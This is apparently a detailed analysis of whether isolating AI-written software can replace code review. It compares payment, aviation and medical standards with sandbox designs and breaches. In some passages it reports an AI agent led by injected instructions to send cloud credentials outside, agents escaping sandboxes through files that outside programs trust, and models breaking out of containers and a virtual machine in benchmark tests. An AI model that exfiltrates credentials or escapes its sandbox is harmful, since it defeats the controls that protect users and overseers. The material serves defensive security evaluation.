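Team-NB also discusses a device with control software that could kill a patient and a separate protective system to prevent that. The protective system's software is also Class C, because software that controls a hazard takes the class of that hazard. The protective system doesn't lower the class of the control software either. Under the first edition, only a hardware safeguard could do that, and only by one class. Training, warnings in the manual and having a doctor check the result didn't count. A team that relies on customers to notice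 a bad PDF is using much the same kind of safeguard.

In another of Team-NB's examples, a program flips a medical image while importing it, the doctor mistakes left for right, and the patient loses the wrong leg. Segregating the program on its own processor wouldn't have prevented this, just as a container doesn't stop the converter from misreading a decimal comma.

### Networks outside the payment-card rules

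Organisations that handle payment cards must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. It covers the systems that store, process or transmit card data, known as the cardholder data environment, and anything that could affect their security. Isolating that environment from the rest of the network, called *segmentation*, is optional, but without it the entire network falls within the assessment.

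The concession is larger than in any of the other fields. A properly isolated component falls entirely outside the assessment, so it no longer has to meet the standard's requirements for software development, which include reviewing custom code before release.

The condition is correspondingly strict. The component must be unable to affect the security of card data "even if that component was compromised", regardless of how likely a compromise is or how good the code is. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017), written for an earlier version of the standard, assumes an attacker with administrator access to the component.

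Under the guidance, a system that connects to the cardholder data environment stays in scope, whatever the connection is for. A firewall that lets only approved traffic through makes the connection safer, but it doesn't count as segmentation that reduces scope. The converter would therefore stay in scope if it saved its PDFs to a server that also held card data. If customers uploaded documents containing card numbers, the converter would be processing card data itself and would be in scope even inside a container.

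The organisation has to show that a system is out of scope, and the guidance recommends starting from the assumption that everything is in scope. Under PCI Security Standards Council rules, the systems that enforce the segmentation are themselves in scope, the organisation has to confirm its scope every year, and an outside or internal assessor has to verify that the segmentation is adequate. Testers must also try to break through the segmentation at least once every 12 months and after any change, according to WithPCI's *11.4.5 If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks*, which reproduces the current requirement. Service providers have to test every six months.

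Even so, the PCI Security Standards Council warns against neglecting the systems left out of scope. In a common kind of data breach, attackers enter a system that the organisation considered out of scope, then move from one system to the next until they reach card data. In those cases, either the separation failed or the scope was set wrongly.

### What the rules have in common

| Rule | What it relaxes | Condition for the component | What someone must show about the barrier |
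|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of 2 | Choice of language | It runs with low privilege | The privileged side reads only a simple format and checks it |
| RLBox | Trust in a library's internals | It can reach only its own memory | The calling code checks returned values before relying on them |
| DO-178C | Software level | Its own failure would have milder effects | The partitioning meets the highest level involved |
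| IEC 62304 | Safety class | It can't contribute to equally serious harm | The segregation works, with evidence |
| PCI DSS | The whole standard | It can't affect card data even if compromised | An assessor verifies the segmentation and testers attack it regularly |

All five rules move at least some of the assurance from the component to the barrier. This is most explicit in aviation, where the barrier inherits the highest assurance level. Medical device rules come close, since protective software takes the class of the hazard it controls, and PCI DSS keeps segmentation systems in the assessment. The two browser rules are looser, though both projects added checks where they stopped trusting the code. Chromium relies on fuzzing and simple formats and accepts that some bugs will remain, and RLBox depends on validators that nobody has proved correct.

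Isolation therefore saves the most work when many components share one barrier. Rushby notes that engineers certify a hardware-based partitioning mechanism once, whereas confining programs by inserting checks into their code adds some analysis for every program. A company with a single converter might spend more on assuring the container than on having someone read the converter, but a company that runs 200 small services on one well-tested platform could spend far less than if it reviewed each service closely.

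The fields differ more in how they treat the interface. The browser projects check what comes out of the sandbox. Aircraft designers can build a function to detect and tolerate bad data from another function. PCI DSS largely avoids the problem because it does not count a connected component as isolated.

The converter's interface is the hardest part to secure. Chromium's PNG method works because a bitmap is much simpler than a PNG. The converter outputs PDFs, which are complicated and which customers will open in their own software. If it were hijacked, it could send them a malicious file that is hard to recognise. The team could copy Chromium by having the sandbox output only plain page images and using a small, carefully reviewed program to assemble them into a PDF, but customers would lose searchable text.

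The relaxations are also more specific than the team's request. Chromium drops a restriction on languages, and a medical manufacturer can skip a detailed design. Only DO-178C and PCI DSS can remove a requirement to review code, and both require more than a barrier. Under DO-178C, the function's own failure must also be minor. Under PCI DSS, a compromised component must be harmless to card data. PCI DSS covers no other harm, so a converter that is out of scope could still leak every salary in the company.

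Once engineers have shown that the barrier works, the aviation and medical rules in effect base the requirement on H_in, the harm inside the boundary. The converter's team has so far offered no evidence that its barrier works. With that evidence, the team could use the same reasoning as the aviation rules to argue for lighter review of a converter that handles public brochures, but not of one that handles payroll files.

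## List what the component can do without escaping

H_in, the harm a component can do while its barrier holds, depends on the component's privileges. An approver can therefore estimate it without reading the code, by listing those privileges and assuming an attacker wrote every line. That assumption is too pessimistic for most components, but it gives an upper limit on H_in, and the list rarely takes long to write.

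### Drawing up the list

Six entries cover most components:

- Data it can read. What counts is everything the sandbox exposes. If the converter opens one document at a time but can see the whole storage area, the entry should say "every customer's documents".
- Data it can change or delete. This needs its own entry because the permissions often differ. Claude Cowork, for example, can open a user's folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion.
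- Credentials it holds, and everything each one unlocks. A stolen password may work from any machine. If a credential never enters the sandbox, Anthropic points out, nothing inside can leak it.
- Destinations it can reach, and what each one lets a caller do. After the upload incident in Claude Cowork, Anthropic decided that permitting an address really means permitting every function available there. Its fix was a proxy that rejects requests to Anthropic's service unless they carry the virtual machine's own session token.
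- Decisions that rest on its output, whether people or programs make them.
- Programs outside the sandbox that trust what it writes.

The first four entries come from the sandbox's configuration and the permissions attached to each credential. The last two don't appear in any configuration file, so the approver has to ask the people who use the output.

Any credentials the component can reach deserve particular scrutiny. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, either by blocking the upload or by keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

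### An invoice service in a perfect sandbox

Suppose the same company has a second AI-written component, which processes invoices that suppliers email. It uses an outside text-recognition service to read each invoice, checks the result against the supplier records, and updates those records when a supplier changes banks. Every evening it writes a file of payments, which a finance program sends to the bank. Suppose also that its sandbox never fails, so e, the chance of escape, is zero.

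| Entry | The invoice service | Possible harm with no escape |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | Invoices and all supplier records | Theft of prices and bank details |
| Data it can change | Supplier records and payment status | False bank details, or unpaid invoices marked as paid |
| Credentials | Database password and text-recognition key | Use of the database from elsewhere, or charges to the company's account |
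| Destinations | Database and text-recognition service | Data leaving through an account that an attacker controls |
| Decisions | Who gets paid, and how much | Wrong payments |
| Programs that trust its files | The finance program and the accountants' spreadsheet software | Either program acting on a false or malicious file |

An attacker who takes over the service with a malformed invoice can steal data using only the permissions in the table. The attacker can read every supplier's record and may be able to send the records out through the text-recognition service. The sandbox permits both steps because the service reads records and sends data to text recognition as part of its normal work.

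Corrupted data can outlast the service. If an attacker uses the service to change a supplier's account number, the database accepts the change, since recording new bank details is part of the service's job. The company then pays that supplier's genuine invoices to the attacker. Replacing the service with flawless code wouldn't stop the payments, because the false number would still be in the records.

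The service can make a wrong payment even if nobody attacks it. If it misreads a decimal comma, an invoice for 412,50 euros becomes a payment of 41,250 euros.

The table also shows which permissions the company could restrict. It could take away the service's right to change bank details and give that job to a person. It could let the service read only the record of the supplier named on the invoice. The finance program could hold any payment above 10,000 euros until someone approves it. These restrictions would lower H_in without any change to the code or the sandbox. Small errors would still get through. If the service overpaid 200 invoices a day by 50 euros each, the company would lose 10,000 euros a day even if no payment exceeded the limit.

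### The apps built with Lovable

Lovable lets people without technical training create websites and apps by describing what they want. Many of these apps keep their data with Supabase, a separate company that hosts databases. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes finding a flaw in one such site, Linkable, on 20 March 2025. Palmer changed one of the site's database requests and got back the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

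The next day Palmer and a colleague checked sites from Lovable's showcase. Their script opened each site's homepage, recorded the requests it made to outside services, and tried changing each request to retrieve all the data instead of a few records. Of 1,645 sites, 170 (10.3%) exposed data this way, through 303 separate addresses. The data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for paid services.

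The script checked only homepages and never signed in, so it probably missed some exposures on those sites. The sites came from a showcase rather than a random sample, so 10.3% may be too high or too low for Lovable's apps in general. In May, Palmer was also able to write to Linkable's database, not just read it, and added a record marked as paid without paying.

According to Palmer, Lovable first denied the problem, and later confirmed receiving a detailed report but never replied to it. On 24 April the company released a security scan for its customers' apps that checked whether a database had any access rules, but not whether the rules were correct. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Lovable had told users that month that their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it suggested a human security review for sensitive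 data. After Palmer published the flaw in May, Lovable said its security was not yet where it wanted it to be. The official entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), records that Lovable disputes the vulnerability, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

Isolating these apps could not have protected their data. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, explains that the app runs in the visitor's browser and sends requests straight to the database, using a key that is public by design. The only protection is row-level security, a set of database rules for who may read or change each row. In the exposed apps those rules were missing or too loose, so anyone could send the database a request and get an answer without breaking into the app. Browsers already confine the pages they run, and a tighter sandbox around the page would not have blocked requests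 sent from outside it.

Albergotti proposes that companies like Lovable build sandboxes around their customers' apps to limit the damage, and accepts that the apps would then do less. This could work if the sandbox also kept strangers away from the database, but then the protection would come from the access policy. Alex Stamos, the security chief at SentinelOne, instead recommends a design in which the public never reaches the database. A server checks what each user may see and fetches only that. This is safer, but it moves access control into server code. Coding agents handled access control badly in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, so someone would still need to review that part.

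Checking that an access rule exists isn't enough either. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an education app whose access check blocked signed-in users and gave everyone else full access, which exposed 18,697 user records.

A similar case followed in early 2026 at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder said he had written none of its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found that its Supabase database had no row-level rules. Anyone could read 1.5 million login tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys for other companies' services. Fortune (2026) also reported the exposure.

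Moltbook's team secured the database about three hours after Wiz first contacted them, but it took several rounds of fixes. After the first fixes blocked outsiders from reading sensitive tables, Wiz could still edit other people's posts. An approver who had listed only what outsiders could read would have missed this.

### Privileges nobody meant to grant

The list is only useful if it describes what the component can actually do, which may be more than the team intended. In May 2026 the security company Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). Many were presumably meant to be public, but about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Employees had been publishing internal tools on the open web, often without basic access controls.

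A component in a container usually gets its actual privileges from deployment files, which tell a cloud platform what to create and what each part may do. Language models increasingly write these files too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of research, lists the usual mistakes in generated files. They may grant excessive cloud permissions even when the user asks for a secure configuration. They may also run the container as root, the account with full control inside it, or attach a default account with far more privileges than the component needs. The survey attributes many of these mistakes to public examples in the models' training data. It also warns that generated logging code may record whole requests, including access tokens and personal data, so the log belongs on the list of places the component can send data.

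*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 89 requests for deployment files. Only 7% of the results were fully secure. Newer models have replaced both, and the requests were written to invite mistakes, so the figure is weak evidence of how a current model would handle a neutral request. A more useful finding is that 75% of GPT-4o's files and 56% of Gemini's contained a flaw that the model didn't mention. Explicitly asking for secure code reduced those shares to 44% and 34%.

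AI review may not reliably catch excess privilege. Firouzi and colleagues also gave the models 169 insecure snippets from a programming forum, 19 of which granted administrator rights by default. When simply asked for a security analysis, GPT-4o flagged 12 of the 19 and Gemini flagged 11. A more detailed prompt helped both models find more flaws overall, but GPT-4o then flagged only seven of the administrator cases and Gemini only nine. These are small numbers from old models, but an approver still shouldn't assume that a file's permissions are sensible because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong.

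Defaults are harder to spot because the dangerous setting may not appear in the file. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* documents a service for running code that a program receives or generates at runtime, including AI-written code. Unless a developer sets one option, the new code inherits the network access of the program that started it, which usually means the whole public internet. The starter example in the documentation sets this option to block the network, but if a developer leaves that line out, everything still works. For the most secure design, Cloudflare recommends blocking the internet first and then granting access to specific resources.

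The same design also helps the team's argument. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing workerd* (2022), a program on this platform can contact an internal service only if its configuration grants a connection to that service. Anyone can therefore see which internal services the program can reach without reading its code. Ordinary web requests go only to public addresses by default, so an attacker can't trick the program into contacting an internal one. Agents in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues almost never prevented this attack in their own code, so the platform does better here. A team still has to block access to the public internet itself.

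The team can find the component's actual privileges by running a small test program in its place, with the same account and settings, and recording which files it can open and which addresses it can reach. For the converter, this would show whether it can read only the current document or every customer's files. The team can also compare a month of the converter's activity with the permissions it granted, and remove those the converter never used. Isolation can make that comparison harder. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, companies could no longer use their security monitoring to observe activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

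### Files that other programs trust

The last entry on the list is easy to overlook because the component may do nothing except write a file it is supposed to write. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven findings about the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring such agents. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

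In these cases, an agent that could write only in its project folder still affected the rest of the machine, because programs outside the sandbox constantly read that folder and treat some of its files as instructions. These cases count as escapes under the definition, since the agent's instructions ran where the sandbox was meant to prevent it. But a team that asked only how often attackers break through the sandbox itself would have missed most of them.

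Developers fixed five of the seven flaws. Google downgraded the other two, both in Antigravity, because it considered them difficult to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* gives a similar account.

Coding agents are an extreme case because developers' machines have many programs that act on project files automatically. Far fewer programs are likely to act on the PDFs that the converter writes to storage. Other software may still index each PDF, make a preview image or scan it for viruses, and each of those programs has to parse a file that a hijacked converter could have crafted. The invoice service is riskier than the converter because the finance program turns its file directly into payments.

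The approver should know which program reads each file or message that leaves the sandbox, what that program does with it and what privileges the program has. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. Where that isn't possible, the reading program has to treat the file as hostile, as Chromium's privileged process does with a decoded image. For the invoice service, the finance program could accept only a fixed list of fields and check each account number against records that the service can't change.

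### What the maker of the sandbox promises

Everything so far assumes that the sandbox works. Before relying on one, an approver should find out whether its maker considers it a security boundary, since a maker may ship an isolation feature without promising to fix every bypass.

Under Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, a component counts as a security boundary only if Microsoft names it as one. Microsoft intends to fix flaws that break a named boundary if they are serious enough. AppContainer, a sandbox for Windows applications, is a named boundary, but this commitment depends on the capabilities the developer gave the application. If a developer lets an application read a folder, the commitment doesn't cover the application reading that folder.

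Microsoft has a separate list of features that make attacks harder but may have limits by design. By default, it doesn't issue a security update when someone finds a way around one of them. Some sound a lot like sandboxing, such as Controlled Folder Access, which protects files from applications that may be malicious, and a feature that stops a program from starting other programs. Microsoft reasons that getting around such a feature is not a direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a real boundary or some other way in. That reasoning is reasonable for an extra layer of protection, but it fits poorly when a team wants to rely on its sandbox in place of review, as the converter's team does.

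A component's privileges can also decide whether a boundary exists. Microsoft does not treat the line between an administrator and the ordinary Windows kernel as a boundary, because administrators can switch off security features. Although Windows Server Containers aren't boundaries themselves, Microsoft says the normal Windows boundaries still apply to an application that runs in one under an unprivileged account. A team that runs everything in these containers as an administrator therefore loses some of that protection.

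The promise may also cover a hosted service but not the software inside it. Cloudflare runs customers' code on a service called Workers and publishes much of the underlying program as workerd, which anyone can run on their own machines. *Introducing workerd* has a section headed "workerd is not a Secure Sandbox". The program is supposed to deny access to anything the configuration doesn't grant, but by itself it can't adequately protect against bugs in its code or in V8, the JavaScript engine it uses, or against flaws in the processor. Cloudflare tells anyone running untrusted code in workerd to put workerd inside another sandbox, such as a virtual machine.

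Yet Cloudflare recommends Dynamic Workers, part of its hosted platform, for "securely sandboxing code you do not trust". The statements are compatible because the hosted service adds protections that workerd lacks. Cloudflare installs fixes for V8 as soon as they are available, separates customers by risk, and relies on features of its own servers that it can't package for others. If the converter's team ran workerd on its own company's servers, it would have to supply those protections itself and couldn't cite Cloudflare's promise about the hosted service.

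## Test the argument on personal apps written by AI

The case for lighter review is probably strongest for an app that one person asks a language model to build for their own use. That person may not be able to read code, few other people will use the app, and a proper review could cost more than the app is worth. Kenton Varda, the creator and lead engineer of Cloudflare Workers, has built a platform for apps like this, which he calls gadgets. In his conference talk *Gadgets*, Varda (2026) made the team's argument in its boldest form: "There is no security bug you can have in this code that matters."

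Varda compares the platform to an office suite in which every document is an app with its own code. His gadgets include a shared whiteboard, a filter for email in Spanish, which he doesn't speak, and a tool that sorts code changes waiting for his review. He also asked Claude to make slides and let it add features to the slide app as needed. It added a box for pasting in SVG drawings, which can contain JavaScript. Such a box can let an attacker's script run in another user's browser, a flaw called cross-site scripting. Varda thinks it doesn't really matter on this platform whether the flaw is there.

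### How the platform confines a gadget

Each gadget has a client, which draws what the user sees, and a server part, which keeps the data. The model writes both. When someone edits a slide, the change passes through these steps:

1. The client runs in an iframe with no origin of its own. An origin is the identity, based on a web address, that a browser uses to decide which cookies, stored data and other pages some code may read. Without one, the client can't read the page around it or use the person's signed-in session.
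2. A Content Security Policy, which is a set of rules that the browser enforces on what a page may load or contact, blocks the client from the outside world.
3. The client can still send messages to the parent page, the trusted page that surrounds the iframe. It sends the edited slide this way, and the platform forwards it to the gadget's server part.
4. The server part saves the slide. It runs in one of Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers, with no network access either.

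A script hidden in a drawing could therefore run inside the slide app, but it would have nowhere to send the slides.

Step 4 works only if the developer has switched off the Dynamic Worker's network access, as the annotated version of the talk points out. That version concludes, more narrowly than Varda, that a bug in the generated code need not give the code any power beyond the gadget's existing boundary. InfoQ's *Cloudflare OS* (2026) reports that Cloudflare has since released the platform as open source under that name, with Varda as lead architect. A directory entry, also titled *Cloudflare OS*, describes the released gadgets as having internet access switched off. In October Cloudflare (2026) opened a waiting list for companies that want it to run the platform for them.

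### One copy of the app for each document

Varda's slide app holds a single slide deck. Anyone who wants a second deck makes a second copy of the app, with its own data. To share a deck, the owner shares the whole app, so the platform can control who opens it without relying on the generated code.

This choice provides much of the protection. The iframe and the network block stop a gadget from sending data to strangers, but they would not stop an ordinary web app from showing one customer's slides to another in a normal reply. They also would not have protected the Lovable apps, which lacked proper access rules. Varda's platform does address such flaws, because it controls who may see what in one place outside the unread code, where engineers can review it once for all gadgets.

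Varda tried the idea earlier in Sandstorm, a platform for running web apps on one's own server. Each separate copy of an app is a "grain", so a user with ten spreadsheets has ten grains. Sandstorm's apps had a history of published vulnerabilities, so the team could test the design against them. Asheesh (2016), who did the analysis with Varda, reported that Sandstorm had "wholly or partly" mitigated 95% of the vulnerabilities they examined before anyone disclosed them. That is encouraging, but the team was assessing its own product, and "partly" could include very limited mitigation. The team also conceded that no software "will ever protect all user data from all bugs in all programs" (Sandstorm, 2016).

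Sandstorm (2025) reported a later incident in which some apps had issued access tokens with more permissions than they needed. The platform limited most of the damage because different customers normally have different grains. But for one app, the exposed records could have singled out 911 visitors' IP addresses by location. A platform can decide who gets into a document, but if those people should have different permissions, the app may still have to enforce them correctly.

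Some software can't be divided this way. In a payroll app, each employee should see only their own row, while the finance department sees the whole table. Giving each employee a separate copy of the app would protect the rows, but other code would have to combine them for the finance department, and that code would need careful review.

The team could easily split the converter's work by document, starting a fresh copy for each upload. Each copy would receive only that document, with no storage credential or network access, and the platform would collect the PDF. If a malicious document hijacked a copy, the copy could read only that document. This would probably reduce the harm an attacker could do inside the sandbox more than moving the existing converter to a stronger sandbox would.

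### A reviewed core with unread extensions

Simon Willison has built something similar for Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring and publishing databases. *Datasette Apps* (Willison, 2026) describes the system, in which each app is a single file of HTML and JavaScript in a sandboxed iframe, with a policy that blocks outside sites. An app has no access to data by default. Its creator chooses which databases it may read, and it can change data only through specific queries that someone has saved and allowed it to use. According to Datasette's official announcement, this lets people build apps with AI "without fear that AI mistakes could leak or damage our data".

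Shortly before the launch, Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to evaluate the plug-in's security, and it found a serious flaw in the platform's own rules. An app ran its queries with the access of whoever opened it, and anyone allowed to create apps could choose which outside sites their app could contact. An ordinary user could therefore have built an app that sent an administrator's private data to an outside site when the administrator opened it. The mistake was to trust everyone who could create apps with the data of everyone who opened them.

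In *datasette-apps 0.1a2*, Willison (2026) moved the choice of which outside sites an app can contact to a separate permission meant for trusted staff. Administrators can also offer other users a list of approved sites. The app form still warns that an app could send private data to any site on its list.

Gadgets would have been less exposed to this problem. A gadget holds only its own document, so an administrator who opens one doesn't automatically give it access to other data. Datasette Apps can't rely on that separation because its purpose is to let many apps query the same databases.

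The Datasette announcement also lists ways that a web page can leak data, including links, images and stylesheets. Their web addresses can carry data to the server that receives the request. Datasette Apps asks for confirmation before it opens an external link. Varda's talk doesn't cover how Gadgets handles links, but the claim that a gadget can't leak anything depends on that too.

Willison expects people to use apps whose code nobody has read, but he says that he reviewed Datasette Apps, which confines them, "extremely closely", especially the parts related to security. Jeremy Morrell makes the general argument for this division in *Extensible Software in the age of LLMs*, which Willison (2026) quotes. Morrell hypothesizes that developers can build an app as "a solid, accountable core" and let users extend it safely with code from language models. The models make extensions easy to write,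 and modern sandboxes make them easy to deploy.

The cost of review supports Morrell's argument. If a company's staff make 1,000 different gadgets, reading each one for half an hour at $100 an hour would cost $50,000, and staff could change any gadget the next day by asking an agent for a new feature. The same money would pay for 500 hours of work on the platform that all the gadgets share. But this helps only if the company or its supplier does that work. The converter's team has proposed leaving the extension unread but has not said who is accountable for the core.

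### How previews took over ChatGPT accounts

ChatGPT's HTML previews use much the same design as the client half of a gadget. When a chat contains the code for a small web page, ChatGPT can display the page in a restricted iframe at a separate web address. The page can run scripts, but it can't read the signed-in ChatGPT page around it. But in October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs found that a preview could take over the account of someone who opened a shared chat (Goyal, 2026, *Do the Math*).

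The iframe itself worked as intended, but, as Goyal puts it, "two unrelated features had accidentally created a path across the sandbox." The isolation relied on trusted code in the parent page rejecting messages from the confined frame. ChatGPT had loaded a mathematics library into that page to draw graphs, and the library accepted messages without checking who had sent them or whether their contents were safe. The preview could therefore get an attacker's code running as part of the ChatGPT website.

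The attacker's code could then do almost anything on the website that the victim could. In tests between separate accounts, the researchers listed a victim's conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to their own server. In one version of the attack, the victim only had to open the link. Parameter reported no use of the flaw against real users, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026).

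The researchers reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it, raised it to P1, its most serious category, and by 26 October had changed the website to reject the messages the attack relied on. It paid a $5,000 bounty. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) considered that a bit cheap for such a serious vulnerability. Bounties matter to anyone who relies on a platform because they are one way its maker pays outsiders to review it.

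Reviewing AI-written previews before release would not have prevented this, because an attacker could create the malicious preview and send it to a victim without going through a release process. A review of the ChatGPT page might have caught the flaw, but only if the reviewer had checked every library on the page that listens for messages. The graph and preview features could each have passed a separate review. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to consider what the preview could reach once the graph was on the same page.

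A gadget's client can also send messages to its parent page, so Gadgets depends on the same assumption. Datasette Apps uses a private message channel that closes if the iframe moves to another page. This protects messages on the channel, but the iframe can still send ordinary messages to any other listener in the parent page. An attacker who took over the parent page in Gadgets could presumably open every gadget that the victim can, so the separation between documents would be lost as well.

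Other preview flaws have been simpler. Open WebUI, a self-hosted AI platform, let its HTML previews run scripts with the same identity as the page around them. The HTML standard warns about this combination of settings, and the security company Rapid7 said it largely nullified the sandbox. Open WebUI's developers fixed the problem in version 0.6.5. An approver could find that mistake by reading one line of configuration, whereas finding the ChatGPT flaw took a detailed study of how two features interacted. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported another flaw in ChatGPT's previews, since patched, that let chat data out despite a mode meant to restrict it.

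None of this refutes Varda's claim about the generated code. If the platform holds, a cross-site scripting bug in the slide app matters much less than the same bug in an ordinary website. But every gadget then depends on the platform, so a mistake there can affect all of its users. Sandstorm shows that even a good design needs outside review. Varda (2017) reports that DevCore, a security company commissioned by Taiwan's Department of Cyber Security, praised Sandstorm's security design but found several issues. The team fixed them in one release, which servers with automatic updates were due to receive within 24 hours. Varda's talk on Gadgets included no comparable results from outside testers.

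### Wrong results and outside services

Varda dismisses security bugs on the grounds that the code can't leak anything. But an attacker may want to change data rather than steal it. A script that gets into a shared slide deck could delete the slides or alter a figure just before a meeting without contacting anything outside the gadget. Keeping old versions of each document would limit the loss, but only if someone noticed the change.

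A gadget can also make mistakes without an attacker. If the slide app puts text in the wrong place, its user will see it. The email filter is riskier, because it could hide an urgent message in Spanish from someone who doesn't read Spanish and may never look for it. The tool that sorts code changes could put a security fix at the bottom of the list. People can reasonably accept these risks in tools they made for themselves, but a colleague who receives a copy may not know which risks the original user accepted.

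The email filter and the sorting tool also need data from outside services. Varda says the platform can connect to them safely, but he left this out of his talk because he could give "two more talks about that". The directory entry *Cloudflare OS* describes components called Gatekeepers, which control agents' access to services such as Google, Slack and GitHub and can require a person's approval. The design is sensible, but it will give little protection if people approve requests by reflex, as some of Boonstra's colleagues at Google did with code changes.

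Each connector lets a gadget do more without escaping its sandbox, and connectors can be more dangerous together than separately. Suppose a gadget can read one person's mailbox and has no other connection. An attacker who hijacks it with a malicious email can't easily get the messages out. But if the owner later lets the gadget post comments on GitHub, the attacker could use it to publish the messages there. Sharing the gadget can also expose them, because a colleague who opens it might see the owner's messages unless the platform also checks whether the colleague may read that mailbox.

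Varda also wants to run the platform at home and connect it to his home automation system. A faulty gadget could then turn off the heating, and a ban on leaking data would not prevent that. He would run the platform on workerd, so he would need to put another sandbox around it.

The converter could come fairly close to a gadget if the team ran a separate copy for each upload. It would need no outside services, and once someone had reviewed the platform that starts the copies and handles the files, the team could spend much less time looking for exploitable bugs in the converter's code. The team would still have to test that its PDFs show the right invoice amounts. The company's invoice service can't use this approach for most of its work, because it has to change shared supplier records and determine who gets paid.

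## Estimate how often the boundary fails

In the loss formula, e is the chance that someone who has exploited a flaw in the component goes on to escape its sandbox. The converter's team hasn't put a number on it, and no published source supplies one. An approver can still set a range by considering three kinds of failure separately:

- A misconfiguration means that someone set up the sandbox to allow something it was supposed to deny. The operator can find and remove these.
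- A known but unpatched flaw is one that developers have already found, in the sandbox or in the software beneath it, but whose fix hasn't reached this machine. The operator decides how quickly to install fixes but has to wait for suppliers to release them.
- An unknown flaw is one that the developers haven't heard about. The operator can't remove it, but can choose a boundary with less code in it and give attackers less time.

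The range should estimate how often the boundary fails against attackers who have already taken over the converter, since they are probably more skilled than the average person who uploads a bad file.

### Containers with planted weaknesses

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that covers the first two kinds of failure. Each of its 18 tasks had a known weakness planted in or around a container. Eight were dangerous settings or excess privileges, and ten were published flaws, the newest from 2024. An AI agent with a command line inside the container had to read a file on the machine outside. It was told to escape, but not which weakness to look for.

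Each model attempted each task five times, and many attempts cost about a dollar. The strongest models in the first round, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, reliably escaped through the easy misconfigurations, which an expert could exploit within half an hour. They succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty and in none at the two hardest levels.

The paper reports that 49% of all Opus 4.5 runs succeeded. In a comparison with a later model, it also gives an overall figure of 56% for Opus 4.5. It doesn't clearly define this figure, but it matches the share of tasks solved at least once (10 of 18). The 56% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

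The later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding after the model damaged it. Part of the improvement may come from letting each run use 40 times as much text as in the first round, but attackers can pay for more text too. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would alert a defender, but a crash could still be expensive for a company that runs other services on the same machine.

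The test conditions favoured the attacker because every task had a weakness, nobody was watching for an attack, and the agent had full administrative rights inside most of the containers. A fully patched host would have none of the ten published flaws. The tests excluded escapes from virtual machines. An approver can reasonably conclude that if a container has a weakness of this kind, a capable attacker will find it, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many containers have one.

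The researchers accidentally produced a little evidence on that question. While they were building the benchmark, models found four unintended ways out, two of which relied on default login details the researchers had left in place. If specialists in sandbox escapes can make that mistake, the converter's team probably can too.

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default, citing the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre cautions that the kernel's separation of a standard container is generally not a strong security boundary by itself. It recommends at minimum a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Microsoft gives similar advice for systems that run untrusted programs, so the team would be going against both organisations' advice if it relied on its container alone.

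### An ordinary virtual machine

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test of whether a virtual machine could contain GPT-5.6-Cyber, an AI model built for security work. OpenAI had given Trail of Bits, a security company, early access to the model. An engineer told the model to break out of a virtual machine on a Linux development computer, and updated the computer's software after each success.

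| State of the computer | Flaws the model used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As the engineer normally ran it | A recently published flaw | The computer froze after about an hour |
| All the distribution's updates installed | Two flaws with public fixes that the distribution hadn't shipped | Escape |
| Virtual machine software rebuilt from the newest source | Three unknown flaws, and one whose fix hadn't reached the distribution | Escape, after about 12 hours of work |

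Trail of Bits counts all three as escapes. The first is debatable because the attack froze the computer before it succeeded, although the engineer had no doubt that the model would have got it working.

The second result is the most useful for the converter's team because it shows that a fully patched host can still be exposed to known flaws. The engineer had installed every update the Linux distribution offered, yet the computer still had flaws that other developers had already fixed. One of these flaws had no entry in the public list of vulnerabilities, so a scanner that relies on that list would have missed it.

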